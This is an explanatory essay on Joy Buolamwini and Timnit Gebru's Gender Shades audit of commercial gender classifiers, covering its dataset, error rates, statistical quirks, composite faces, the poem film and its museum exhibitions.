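# Gender Shades: the facial-analysis audit, its images and its exhibitions

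## From a white mask to the audit of three companies, 2015–2018

Gender Shades is a study of how accurately commercial software guesses people's gender from their faces. It is an algorithmic audit, in which people outside a company test its system on inputs they choose and measure how the errors vary across groups. Joy Buolamwini began it as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab and wrote the best-known account of it with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research. They ran official portraits of 1,270 members of six national parliaments through products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a Chinese computer-vision company. *Gender Shades* (2018) reported that all three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8% to 34.7%, while none got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong. The name also covers the public side of the work, which consists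 of average faces, charts and a video that museums and festivals later showed.

### The mirror and the mask

The audit grew out of an art project. In October 2015, Buolamwini proposed the Aspire Mirror for a Media Lab course in which students read science fiction and build something inspired by it. The device would lay an image, such as an animal or a quotation, over the viewer's reflection. Buolamwini's web page for the project, *Aspire Mirror*, lists a half-silvered mirror, a monitor, a webcam and a ready-made software library for detecting and tracking faces.

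The software library was supposed to keep the image in place as the viewer moved, but it had trouble following Buolamwini's face. She tells the story in an exhibition essay, *Joy Buolamwini*, which the Barbican Centre in London later put online. One night she came back from a party with a white Halloween mask and, as a last resort, put it on. "In the mirror, I became a lion," she writes. When she took the mask off, the software lost her face again. It picked up her lighter-skinned colleagues almost at once, and she used a lighter-skinned volunteer to demonstrate the mirror.

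In a 2016 TED talk, Buolamwini recalled two earlier encounters with the problem. As an undergraduate, she had to borrow her roommate's face to finish an assignment to make a robot play peek-a-boo. In Hong Kong, a start-up's demonstration of its robot worked on every visitor until her turn came. The start-up had used the same generic software as she had. Another Media Lab project, in which people painted a wall by moving their faces, reused the mirror's code and had the same problem with darker-skinned people.

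In May 2016, Buolamwini named the pattern the "coded gaze". In the TED talk, this is her term for algorithmic bias. In her 2018 New York Times essay, *When the robot doesn’t see dark skin*, she uses it more fully to describe how the priorities and prejudices of the people who design AI systems, conscious or not, shape what the systems do. She told the journalist Mosley, in *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation*, that the idea is related to the "male gaze" and the "white gaze", and that it concerns who has the power to shape technology.

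Developers train such software on many example pictures of faces. She reasons that if most of those faces are pale, a white mask can match the learned pattern more closely than a dark-skinned human face does. That is plausible, but it is a hypothesis about one software library and a handful of faces. Poor lighting, or a camera that exposes dark skin badly, could produce the same failure.

The mirror failed at *face detection*, which means deciding whether an image contains a face and where. This is only one of several tasks that people call "facial recognition". In *gender classification*, software labels a detected face female or male. In *face identification*, it matches a face against a gallery of known people, as when police search a database for a suspect. Identification made the matter urgent for Buolamwini. She read a 2016 Georgetown Law report which found that more than 117 million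 American adults were in face recognition networks that police could search, using systems nobody had audited for accuracy. Gender Shades, however, tested only gender classification.

Buolamwini turned from face detection to gender classification after testing a photograph of herself. Once her TED talk was online, she thought someone might want to check her claims, so she ran her profile picture through the public demos of several face-analysis products. She reports on a question-and-answer page, MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, that two demos found no face and the other two found one and labelled it male. She could not tell from one portrait whether the problem lay in her particular features or was more general, so she needed to test many faces.

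This became her master's thesis. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini (2017) says she chose gender classification because companies were already selling it with some confidence and it was cheap to test. Gebru joined her for the 2018 paper, which has the same main title, better skin-type labels and slightly different numbers.

### A test set of politicians

Developers judge face software on benchmarks, which are standard sets of labelled photographs. If a benchmark includes very few people from a group, nobody may notice that the software performs very badly on that group, so Buolamwini first labelled the skin type of the people in two existing benchmarks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released IJB-A in 2015, with 500 public figures explicitly meant to be geographically diverse. Adience, a 2014 benchmark for gender and age classification, used photographs that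 people had uploaded to Flickr. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of the Adience subjects whose pictures were clear enough to label.

Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, or 22 people. A system could mislabel a third of them and lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy.

Some of this skew may come from face detectors that miss darker faces, the same fault that led Buolamwini to wear the mask. Researchers often build face datasets by running a detector over pictures from the internet and keeping the faces it finds. If the detector misses darker faces, they never enter the test that would have exposed the fault. Buolamwini raises this as a possible explanation for Adience, along with the possibility that few Flickr users had dark skin. IJB-A drew on public figures, and most public figures with plentiful press coverage are men.

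Buolamwini therefore built her own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB). She wanted a rough balance of women and men and of skin types, in pictures she could share with few worries about privacy. She used members of parliament because they are public figures with known identities, and governments post their portraits under permissive licences. She chose countries from a world ranking by women's share of parliamentary seats, which Rwanda led. Sweden, Finland and Iceland also ranked high and supplied lighter-skinned members. She included Senegal and South Africa, the next African countries on the list, to balance them. Of the people in the finished set, 44.6% were female, 46.4% were darker-skinned, and 21.3% were darker-skinned women.

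The choice left the set with no parliaments from Asia or the Americas. It also left only one picture of each person, which rules out any test of identification. Skin type is closely tied to continent, since every Rwandan and Senegalese member counted as darker and 96.9% of the Europeans counted as lighter. The pictures are easy to analyze because they are posed and evenly lit, and their subjects are cooperating. Buolamwini and Gebru call this an optimistic sample and expect higher error rates on everyday photographs.

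They sorted faces by skin type rather than race because racial categories vary between countries and over time, and people within one category can look very different. A benchmark of light-skinned Black Americans would reveal little about how software handles dark skin. Skin type also affects the photograph itself, since default camera settings favour lighter skin. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, six types that dermatologists use to assess how skin responds to ultraviolet light and therefore its risk of cancer. The scale is crude for this purpose because three of its six types can apply to people whom others perceive as White, which leaves only three for most of the world.

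It is easy to misjudge skin type by one step when working from a photograph, so the two authors merged the types into "lighter" (I to III) and "darker" (IV to VI). A one-step error then changes a person's group only between types III and IV, and only 54 of the 1,270 people in the set were type IV in the thesis's labelling.

One person without training in dermatology did that first labelling. For the paper, three annotators, including both authors, labelled the faces again, and Helen Raynham, a board-certified surgical dermatologist, supplied the definitive skin types. The number of people classed as darker-skinned fell from 596 to 589. The error rates for darker-skinned women also changed little (Microsoft's, for instance, rose from 19.6% to 20.8%), so the findings do not depend on the first labeller's judgement.

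The annotators assigned gender labels based on names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and photographs. They used two labels because the companies' products returned only two. Buolamwini and Gebru call this binary a reductionist view that leaves out transgender people, and point out that no company's documentation made clear whether its software was meant to detect sex or gender identity. In the audit, "female" and "male" refer to subjects perceived as women or men.

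Nobody can now download the image set and repeat the audit. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded in 2016, has stopped distributing the portraits because European data-protection law now covers many of them, according to its page *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The League has announced a release of the companies' original outputs instead.

### The error rates

The audit tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in April and May 2017. Microsoft and IBM were obvious choices because they had large market shares and public demonstrations of their products. The audit included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries each tend to do better on their own populations. All three companies sold gender classification to software developers, who sent in a picture and got back a label. Google offered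 no public gender classifier at the time.

The error rate is the share of a group's faces that received the wrong label:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

IBM's and Face++'s systems each misclassified the gender of about one in three darker-skinned women. Random guessing between the two available labels would have been wrong half the time.

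Some differences in the table are too small to mean much. IBM's 0.3% error rate is one misclassified man out of about 385. Face++ had its lowest error rate, 0.7%, on darker men, but that is about two errors, compared with three for lighter men, so the order of those groups could easily be luck. The gap between darker-skinned women and everyone else is far too large to be luck.

Face++'s results show how an overall figure can hide such a gap. Face++ made errors on about 127 of the set's 1,270 faces, for an overall accuracy of 90.0%. About 93 of those errors were on the roughly 271 darker-skinned women, an error rate of 34.5%. This group makes up 21.3% of the set but accounts for nearly three quarters of the errors, which a customer who saw only the overall accuracy would not have known. Splitting the results by a single trait shows only part of the problem, with error rates of 21.3% for all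 women and 16.5% for all darker-skinned people. The 34.5% rate appears only when the two traits are combined. Buolamwini took this approach, called intersectional evaluation, from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's argument that a court can miss discrimination against Black women if it considers race and sex separately.

The same arithmetic shows what appears to be an error in the paper. The four group rates imply a total of about 116 Face++ mistakes, not 127. The published error rate of 4.7% for all lighter-skinned faces implies about 29 mistakes among the roughly 296 lighter-skinned women, or 9.8%. The paper's table gives 6.0%, but the thesis gives 9.86%. Face++ was probably worse on lighter-skinned women than the published figure suggests, though still far better than on darker-skinned women.

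A second oddity is that Buolamwini and Gebru label their accuracy column "positive predictive value". That term normally means the share of faces the software called female that were in fact women. *Are positive predictive values (PPV) a good criterion?*, part of a statistics text that re-analyses the audit, defines it as true positives divided by all positives. The share of women whom the software labels correctly is normally called the "true positive rate", which has a separate column in the paper. For Face++ and darker-skinned women, the paper lists a positive predictive value of 65.5% and a true positive rate of 98.8%.

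The published figures are inconsistent if the headings are correct. Face++ would have labelled about 268 of the 271 women correctly and, based on the men's figure, called about 74 darker-skinned men female. The positive predictive value would then be 268 out of 342, or 78%, not the published 65.5%. If the headings are swapped, Face++ would have labelled about 178 of the women correctly and called about two of the men female. Of the 180 faces it called female, 178 would be women, or 98.9%, which is almost exactly the other published figure. Buolamwini and Gebru also explain the "true positive rate" as if it were predictive value, writing that a face the software calls female is more likely to be labelled correctly than one it calls male.

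So the two names appear to be swapped. This doesn't affect the comparison between groups, because the error rate is still the share of each group that got the wrong label. But anyone who reuses the other columns could be badly misled. The paper's "false positive rate" for women under Face++ is 14.9%, which by the usual definition would mean that Face++ labeled 14.9% of the men female, when it actually did so for 0.7% of them.

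The error rates in Buolamwini's thesis also appear to leave out people whose faces were not detected. Her percentages for Face++ imply 11 errors among 39 Rwandan women and 1 among 24 Rwandan men. These groups total 63 people, but the Rwandan set has 75. The other 12 seem to have received no gender label, presumably because Face++ did not detect a face. For Iceland, the percentages fit all 63 members of the set. This is weak evidence about skin, because the Rwandan portraits varied more in pose and lighting. Still, the failure Buolamwini met in the mirror could happen during the audit without counting as an error.

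### South Africa as a control

Skin type in the set nearly coincides with continent, and the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. The results might therefore reflect the quality of the photographs rather than skin type.

The gap in error rates did not shrink among the South African portraits, as it should have if photography explained it. These portraits were sharp and the most consistent of the six countries' in pose and lighting, and they showed 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned members of parliament. On darker-skinned South African women, the error rates were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. None of the three made a mistake on a lighter-skinned woman, and the only error on a lighter-skinned man was IBM's. Only about 27 of the members were lighter-skinned women, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence by itself,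 but a few errors would not have closed the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru conclude that differences between the countries' pictures do not fully account for the results.

That seems right, but the conclusion is limited. The control holds the parliament constant but does not show how well each portrait captured dark skin, and a camera set up for lighter faces can underexpose darker ones in the same room. Underexposure could still have contributed to the errors on women even though Microsoft made no errors on about 192 darker-skinned South African men, because software that leans towards "male" whenever a face is hard to read would get the men right and the women wrong. Nearly all of Face++'s mistakes on darker faces were women classified as men.

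Buolamwini and Gebru write that darker skin "may not be fully responsible for misclassification", because it may be correlated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a woman or a man, that were rare in the training pictures. The thesis gives the example of software that has learned to associate short hair with men and so mislabels women from places where women usually wear their hair short.

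In her thesis, Buolamwini also tested a fourth system, a research classifier from the makers of Adience, which she and Gebru left out of the paper. The Adience dataset has slightly more lighter-skinned women than lighter-skinned men, yet the classifier mislabelled 31.3% of the lighter-skinned women in the parliamentary set and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini inferred that representation in training may not be the only thing to fix. She could not make the same comparison for the commercial products because none of the three companies had described its training data. Later experiments tested particular causes.

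## Average faces, charts, a video and a poem, 2018

A research paper could reach academics and people who build AI, but Buolamwini also wanted to reach the general public and the officials who decide whether to adopt facial-analysis software. She explains this in her memoir *Unmasking AI* (2023), in a passage that Literary Hub published as *AI, Ain't I a Woman?* So she also presented the audit through charts, a short explainer video and a set of average faces, which are composites of many portraits. In June 2018 she added a poem film about software that mislabels famous Black women. The charts and the video report what the audit measured, while the faces and the poem serve a different purpose and are easy to overinterpret.

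### The same portraits, split again and again

In a talk at the World Economic Forum in January 2019, Buolamwini began with the figures that look best. AI News (2019) gives the sequence. First came one overall accuracy for each company, then separate figures for women and men, then for darker and lighter skin:

| | All faces | Women | Men | Darker skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 89.3% | 97.4% | 87.1% | 99.3% |
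| Face++ | 90.0% | 78.7% | 99.3% | 83.5% | 95.3% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 79.7% | 94.4% | 77.6% | 96.8% |

Only then did she combine the two traits and show the audit's four groups, with darker-skinned women far behind the other three.

Each of these steps divides the same 1,270 portraits differently and shows the audience gaps that a respectable average had hidden. Microsoft's 87.1% accuracy on darker faces, for example, combines 94.0% on darker men and 79.2% on darker women. The ranking of the companies also changes. Face++ beats IBM overall and on darker faces, but loses to it narrowly on women and again on lighter faces. A customer choosing between the two would need to know whose photographs the software would handle. Customers could not look up accuracy by group, because companies did not disclose it. Buolamwini and Gebru write on the project's page that some companies admitted they had never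 checked.

Buolamwini could have divided the portraits into more groups, since they have labels for all six skin types. But the groups would soon get so small that a few errors would change the figures a lot. In her master's thesis, she asks developers to report results for these four groups "at a minimum".

The gap looks larger on a chart of errors than on a chart of accuracy. On an accuracy chart, IBM's bar for darker-skinned women is about two thirds as tall as its bar for lighter-skinned men. On an error chart it would be more than a hundred times as tall, but that ratio depends on the one lighter-skinned man IBM's software misclassified. A change of one or two faces would barely affect the accuracy bars. Buolamwini's thesis also gives an error ratio, reporting that the best classifier was 32 times more likely to misclassify darker-skinned women than lighter-skinned men. In the later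 paper, this ratio is undefined for Microsoft because its software made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

The explainer video presents the same results. A blog post about it, *Facial recognition AIs have a hard time with dark skin*, follows the order of the talk, starting with good overall performance, then better results for men, then for people with lighter skin. It also reports that 93.6% of the Microsoft system's mistakes were on darker-skinned people, or about 75 out of 80. Near the end of the video, Buolamwini warns that "we have entered the age of automation overconfident yet underprepared". She says that if AI is not ethical and inclusive, society may lose gains in civil rights and gender equity "under the guise of machine neutrality". The error rates are a reason to worry about such losses, but they don't measure them.

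The Ford Foundation's short film about Buolamwini's work, *Fighting the “coded gaze”* (2018), also includes some Gender Shades footage by her and Jimmy Day. The film's accessible transcript describes a chart of all three companies' results for the four groups, with the best results for lighter-skinned men and the worst for darker-skinned women.

The transcript calls the products "facial recognition technology", and the blog post uses similar words. AI News asks readers to imagine surveillance with these algorithms, in which darker-skinned women "would be stopped often". That kind of surveillance relies on face identification, which the audit did not test. AI News also attributes the gaps to the shortage of women and minorities in technical careers. That may be part of the cause, but the charts provide no evidence about it.

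### How to average a face

To make an average face, software first marks the same points on every portrait, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It then shifts and warps the pictures until the points line up. Each pixel of the composite is the mean of the pixels at that spot:

A(x) = (I₁(x) + I₂(x) + … + Iₙ(x)) / n

Here n is the number of portraits, and Iₖ(x) is the colour of the k-th aligned portrait at position x. The audit's set has about 271 darker-skinned women, so each would contribute less than 0.4% of a composite of the whole group. Averaging keeps the features that most of them share, but one woman's scar or earring almost disappears, and the skin looks smoother than in any single portrait.

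Gender Shades has two sets of these composites. In their paper, Buolamwini and Gebru show an average woman and an average man for each of the six countries, next to sample portraits. The twelve faces show the range of skin tones in the dataset, from dark in Senegal to light in Finland and Iceland. The other set has one face for each of the audit's four groups. These four still appear at the top of the Algorithmic Justice League's anniversary page, and they now represent the 1,270 people in the dataset because the League no longer distributes the portraits.

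A composite hides how much the members of a group differ. These composites also don't show which faces were misclassified. IBM's software got about 94 of the darker-skinned women wrong and 177 right, and the group's composite blends them. It is a poor guide to why the software failed, because it was never in the test and was made mostly from faces that IBM's software classified correctly.

Francis Galton, the English statistician who later coined the word "eugenics", began using an early version of this technique in the late 1870s. He photographed several people's portraits in turn onto a single plate, lining up the features and giving each portrait an equal fraction of the exposure. If the plate needed 80 seconds of light and there were eight portraits, each got ten seconds. This does roughly what the formula does, without the warping. Galton made composites of convicts, tuberculosis patients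 and Jewish schoolboys, among others, hoping to bring out the face typical of each group. But the convicts looked more respectable in the composites than in their individual portraits.

Galton sorted people by crime, illness or ancestry, blended their faces, and treated the composite as evidence, looking in it for signs of a real type. Gender Shades uses composites as illustrations. Annotators had already sorted the parliamentarians by skin type and perceived gender, and the error rates come from counting individual faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru's findings don't depend on the composites.

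Still, most people see the picture before they read about the method, and a smooth, plausible face captioned "darker female" can look like a claim that such a type exists. The twelve national faces most resemble Galton's plates. Viewers can easily forget that these faces show members of parliament rather than Senegalese or Finns in general.

Averages are also an odd emblem for this study. Buolamwini objects to overall accuracy figures because they conceal the people on whom the software fails. Her charts break those figures down by group, whereas each composite blends many faces into one. In the composites' defence, the four faces match the four groups whose results she wants companies to report, and a group's error rate is an average too. But an error rate shows how often the software fails, which a composite does not. The composites do have one practical merit, since they show the range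 of skin tones in the test without singling out any politician as an example of a software error.

### From Wakanda to Sojourner Truth

Early in 2018, Buolamwini made her first attempt to show what a wrong label means to one person, which composite faces could not do. She used the cast of *Black Panther*, a superhero film set in a fictional African country. She took on Deborah Raji, who had helped check the references in her thesis, as a research intern to run the actors' faces through five companies' systems. They called the result the Black Panther Face Scorecard. The article about it came out just after the film passed $1 billion at the box office, according to MIT Media Lab's *Black Panther Face Scorecard*.

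Nine characters each got a scorecard, according to Quartz's *Black Panther's diverse cast may have trouble getting recognized by AI*. The systems guessed the gender of every male character correctly but made several mistakes on the women. Okoye, a general with a shaved head, got the lowest score, 6 points out of 18, and two of the systems found no face in her picture. The article's author had suspected this would happen because of her hairstyle and darker skin, but one actor's results can't separate the effects of the two. IBM's system estimated that Angela Bassett, who was in her late fifties, was between 18 and 24, and Buolamwini jokes that perhaps not all algorithmic bias was bad.

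Buolamwini moved on to real women, partly because the scorecards made colleagues and corporate visitors smile and the characters felt safely remote from everyday life. She chose Michelle Obama, Serena Williams and Oprah Winfrey, and from earlier generations the abolitionist Sojourner Truth, the journalist Ida B. Wells and Shirley Chisholm, the first Black congresswoman. She looked for widely used pictures of them, and Raji ran these through systems including IBM's, Amazon's and Microsoft's.

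In the Literary Hub extract, Buolamwini writes that seeing the faces beside labels like "clean shaven adult man" was different from reading the results in a spreadsheet. One system labelled Williams male. Another attached "toupee" to a picture of Obama as a schoolgirl, which made Buolamwini think of the harsh chemicals that had once straightened her hair. A system found no face in a picture of the young Winfrey, which reminded her of the white mask.

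She began by writing a script for a second explainer video. In it she would play the analyst and explain the results as misogynoir, Moya Bailey's term for the particular ways people insult or discriminate against Black women. She showed the draft to a teaching assistant from a film class, who asked what had motivated her. She answered that she wanted people to see what it means when technology companies' systems box women into stereotypes. He asked whether she had considered making a poem instead. She had filled notebooks with verse for years but shown it to almost nobody. The first lines came to her the next morning, including the question "Can machines ever see my queens as I view them?"

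The poem still needed the pictures and the labels. The companies had public web pages where anyone could upload a photograph and try the software, so Buolamwini recorded her screen as she did this, loading animations and all. When she uploaded a picture of Truth, Google's system returned the label "gentleman". Truth's famous speech of 1851 had already given the poem its title, and the film came out on 28 June 2018 as Buolamwini's *AI, Ain't I A Woman?*

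The labels come from several kinds of software. Finding no face in Winfrey's picture is a failure of face detection, while labelling Williams male is a failure of gender classification, the task that Gender Shades tested. "Gentleman" and "toupee", and the "coonskin hat" that a system found on Ida B. Wells, look like the output of programs that describe a picture's contents. Gender Shades did not test such programs, or any software from Google or Amazon.

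### What a chosen failure can prove

Buolamwini calls such a recording a counter-demo. In a product demo, such as Steve Jobs presenting the iPhone on stage, a company shows selected successes, whereas she was collecting failures. In her doctoral thesis, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits* (2022), she makes the counter-demo a necessary part of an evocative audit, her term for a way of "humanizing the negative impacts" that algorithmic systems can have. The counter-demo lets other people see the problem for themselves.

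Nobody can work out a failure rate from the failures Buolamwini shows, because she chose only six women, and chose them because her audit had already found that software did worst on women like them. She also left out a comparison group, whereas the *Black Panther* scorecards included the men. Image-describing software puts wrong labels on all sorts of photographs, so unless someone runs similar pictures of famous White women through the same web pages, a viewer can't tell a biased system from one that does badly on everyone. Software may also struggle with nineteenth-century photographs, such as those of Truth and Wells, whoever is in them.

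Viewers may mistake the software's confidence scores for frequencies. The Ford Foundation transcript describes a clip in which Winfrey "appears to be male 76.5% of the time", but the number is almost certainly the software's confidence in its label for one photograph.

Zuckerman (2021), in *Hope and Joy*, largely concedes the point. He supervised both of Buolamwini's theses, and writes that an evocative audit has "an N of one", which makes it hard to generalize from. Like Buolamwini, he answers that nobody has to generalize from it, because the algorithmic audit supplies the statistics. But Buolamwini calls the algorithmic audit's metrics "decontextualized" and says that they don't show the human cost by themselves, or necessarily get anyone to act. A reader can take in an error rate of 34.7% without thinking about what it is like when a machine calls a woman a man. The label on Williams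 reminded Buolamwini of the times in childhood when people asked whether she was a boy or a girl. She describes the two kinds of audit as complementary evidence.

This reply works for part of the film. A clip in which Microsoft's or IBM's classifier calls a darker-skinned woman male illustrates a pattern that Buolamwini and Gebru had measured. The audit didn't cover the company or the task behind the "gentleman" label, so that clip shows only that the failure happened. It is still useful as an answer to product demos, which also show a few chosen cases without an error rate. One wrong label on a well-known woman's photograph is enough to undermine the impression that the product works on everyone.

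Zuckerman also believes the evocative audit made the algorithmic one so well known. He may be right, though he was Buolamwini's adviser and there is no version of Gender Shades without the mask and the film to compare it with. Buolamwini says the audit and the film together reached more than a million people, but that figure doesn't measure how much those people understood.

### Faces against numbers

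Two experiments have compared average faces with plain numbers as a way of conveying bias. For *Face the Facts* (2024), Owens, Freiburger and colleagues made new composites from photographs in psychology databases, of people who had stated their own race and gender. They grouped the faces by whether a gender classifier had labelled them correctly, so their composites show the classifier's results, unlike the Gender Shades composites, which show who was in the test.

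The classifier, from a company called Kairos, labelled 16 of 180 Black women as men (8.9%) and 6 of 151 Black men as women (4.0%). Owens and colleagues picked Kairos because this gap was subtle, reasoning that people would call a blatantly bad system biased however they learned about it.

Each participant saw the results as a table of the four counts and as a set of four average faces, in random order. Participants believed the two versions described different companies' products, and they rated each product from 1 (very biased) to 7 (very unbiased).

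The first experiment had 228 participants, of whom 151 were White and 23 Black. They gave the faces an average rating of 3.87 and the numbers 4.04, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .080). Owens and colleagues conclude that the faces conveyed bias to the same degree as the numbers. That is a little too strong, because a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference, though their confidence interval rules out a large one. In the second experiment, all 223 participants were Black. They gave the faces an average rating of 3.61 and the numbers 4.09, a significant but small difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.27).

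After seeing the faces, the second group also found the product less acceptable for airport security, identity verification and targeted advertising. The first group found it less acceptable only for advertising. When asked at the end which company's product was more biased, just over half of each group said the two were similar. This was correct, because both versions showed the same data.

Owens and colleagues suggest that Black participants may be better at noticing differences between Black faces and more alert to a kind of bias that affects them. That is plausible, but the experiments are weak evidence that the two groups differ. The effect was 0.12 in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second, and the margins of error are wide enough that the gap could be due to chance.

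It is also unclear whether the people who saw more bias in the faces were judging it more accurately. Owens and colleagues averaged the faces in each group "irrespective of sample sizes", so the average face of the 16 misclassified women takes up as much space as that of the 164 women classified correctly, and the average of the 6 misclassified men as much as that of the other 145. A viewer who sees two faces marked correct and two marked incorrect could easily suppose that the software is wrong half the time.

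The average faces show a skin-tone pattern that the counts don't. The misclassified Black women look darker on average than the correctly classified ones, and the misclassified Black men look lighter, so the software may tend to classify darker-skinned faces as male. But one of the composites contains only six men, so a couple of light-skinned individuals could produce the difference among the men. Owens and colleagues recommend showing composites alongside statistics, as Gender Shades does, but neither of their experiments tested the two together.

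## In museums and festivals, from 2019

In 2019, exhibitions in London, Linz and New York included Buolamwini's work on face software, and a new museum in Amsterdam followed in 2020. Several billed it as *Gender Shades*, which could mean the audit, the explainer video or a display built around the poem film, so it's often unclear from a listing what visitors saw. This matters because the explainer presents measured error rates, while the poem film presents failures that Buolamwini picked.

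An earlier display at the Museum of Fine Arts, Boston, seems to have been about the white mask rather than the audit. The Algorithmic Justice League lists it as *The Coded Gaze: Unmasking Algorithmic Bias*. In the video of that name, the software stops detecting Buolamwini's face when she takes off the mask, according to Machine Vision UiB's *The Coded Gaze*.

### What the Barbican showed

*AI: More than Human* ran at the Barbican Centre in London from 16 May to 26 August 2019. The guest curators, Suzanne Livingston and Maholo Uchida, split it into four sections and put Buolamwini's display in the third, "Data Worlds", on AI in everyday life. Some of the neighbouring exhibits were product demos of the kind she responds to with her counter-demos. Affectiva, which sells emotion recognition, had a driving game that tracked players' emotions, and at another exhibit visitors could have themselves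 classified from their image. IBM, one of the three companies in the audit, also had projects in the show.

The Barbican's own texts don't make clear which of her works was on the screen. The Barbican's *AI* (2019), the press release, mentions both Gender Shades and the poem. Google Arts & Culture's *Installation photo from the Barbican's AI* (2019), a photograph of the display by Tristan Fewings, has a caption that calls it the "Gender Shades project". But Domus' *AI* (2019), a design magazine's review, captions a Fewings press photograph with the title of the poem film.

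Going by the reviews, visitors almost certainly saw the poem film and a white mask, presented as part of the Gender Shades project. Debra Benita Shaw gives the fullest description in *Thought Without a Body*, mentioning the film, a wall text and the mask, which looked to her like a death mask. Mason, in *AI* (2019); the arts site Culture Whisper; and a guest at a private view, in Minter Dial's *AI* (2019), also name the film. Domus names only Gender Shades in its text, but the passage closely follows the press release. The explainer may have run as well, but there is no good evidence that it did. None of these writers describes a second video or quotes an error rate from the display.

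If the audit's statistics weren't on display, most visitors saw the failures chosen for the film without them. That would weaken the usual defence of the film, that the audit supplies the numbers. The statistics were in the catalogue, which Mason says cost £29.

In *AI*, her review for Time Out, Waugh calls the film "brilliant" but complains that nobody could hear its audio. Without sound, visitors would have seen a series of wrongly labelled portraits, which would still have been funny or upsetting, but they would have missed the argument of the spoken poem. Mason also found the exhibition's black caption cards hard to find and read in the dark.

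### What reviewers and visitors made of it

Reviewers who disliked much of the exhibition still praised Buolamwini's part of it. Darryl Clifton, who teaches illustration, calls the film "arguably the most important piece in the show" in Eye's *Thinking machine* (2019). Haug, in *AI*, finds it the most conceptually interesting installation. He also writes that the software behind the mask story was trained exclusively on white faces, but Buolamwini says only that software struggles with unfamiliar faces if its training faces are not diverse.

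Mason thought the show celebrated technology too much, and described the film as the only exhibit that confronted racial bias. That is a slight exaggeration, because the next section included Stephanie Dinkins's *Not the Only One*, a talking AI built from the memories of three generations of a Black American family. Shaw reads it as a response to the white bias of AI. But two works are few for so large a show, and Mason's broader complaint seems fair.

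Shaw also saw a problem with fixing the bias, because software that works better on dark skin would make it easier for police to pick out young Black men. Buolamwini makes much the same point in her catalogue essay, warning that accurate software can still be used for racial profiling, covert surveillance and lethal weapons. Visitors wouldn't necessarily have learned this from the film, because its focus on wrong labels can easily suggest that accurate labelling would be enough.

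Amaro, an adviser to the exhibition, questions the focus on errors more directly in another catalogue essay, *What is AI?* He argues that responsibility for racism gets redirected towards "a problem of algorithmic error and computational inefficiency". His essay doesn't mention Buolamwini, but the online version includes photographs of her display.

Two exhibitors, Universal Everything and Nexus Studios, put attendance in London at over 88,000. That is close to the 93,000 who came to *Digital Revolution* in 2014, until then the Barbican's most visited show. It isn't clear whether the 88,000 covers only the ticketed gallery, which held Buolamwini's display, or also the free public areas, where other works stood. The Barbican's Neil McConnon told Museums and Heritage that visitor numbers in the free areas were difficult to monitor. Nobody appears to have published a study of how many people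 stopped at the film or what they took from it.

### The catalogue's figures and the paper's

Buolamwini's catalogue essay, "Facing the Coded Gaze", tells the story from the Aspire Mirror to the audit and gives the highest error rate for each group. Most of her figures are the paper's, rounded:

| | Catalogue essay | 2018 paper, range across the three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter men | no more than 1% | 0.0% to 0.8% |
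| Lighter women | no more than 7% | 1.7% to 7.1% |
| Darker men | up to 12% | 0.7% to 12.0% |
| Darker women | up to 37% | 20.8% to 34.7% |
| Darkest-skinned women | up to 47% | no separate figure |

The 37% doesn't match any company's result in the paper and may be 34.7% with a digit missing. The 47% is harder to check because the paper merges the darker skin types, but it is probably one company's rate for women of type VI alone. If so, the software did little better on them than random guessing, and the figure is less certain than the others because it is based on fewer faces than the paper's 271 darker-skinned women. The 7% for lighter-skinned women repeats the paper's probable mistake about Face++, whose real rate was more likely 9.8%.

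Buolamwini also writes in the essay that most of the systems she tried on her own portrait found no face. The Media Lab's question-and-answer page puts the number at two out of four. The same page contains a bigger mistake, giving an error rate of about 35% for darker-skinned women as an accuracy of just over 30%. That accuracy would mean the software was wrong about nearly 70% of them, which is worse than chance.

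In the essay, Buolamwini wonders what would happen if self-driving cars couldn't detect people of colour. The wall text at the Barbican, as Shaw quotes it, said more firmly that the cars "would find it more difficult to detect darker-skinned pedestrians". The worry is reasonable, but the audit provides no evidence about pedestrian detection, which is a different task from guessing the gender of a face.

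The press release has the most misleading summary. It says Gender Shades showed that facial analysis technology "has a heavy bias towards white males", and Manatakis (2019), in *What you need to know about the Barbican's epic AI exhibition*, repeated the phrase for Dazed, the show's media partner. The audit sorted faces by skin type, not race. Microsoft and IBM did best on lighter-skinned men, but Face++ did better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, by about one face. Microsoft and IBM also did better on lighter-skinned women than on darker-skinned men, so being male was not always a bigger advantage than having lighter skin. The phrase also leaves out the main finding, that all three products did worst on darker-skinned women.

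### Machine learning in Linz

Ars Electronica, an art and technology organisation in Linz, Austria, used Gender Shades to explain how machine learning goes wrong. It included the work in "Understanding AI", an exhibition at its museum, and in its 2019 festival. The museum's web page embeds a video under the title *Gender Shades* and has a still credited to the MIT Media Lab, so the museum probably showed the explainer. The festival's page has the same title but no video, so its exhibit is harder to identify.

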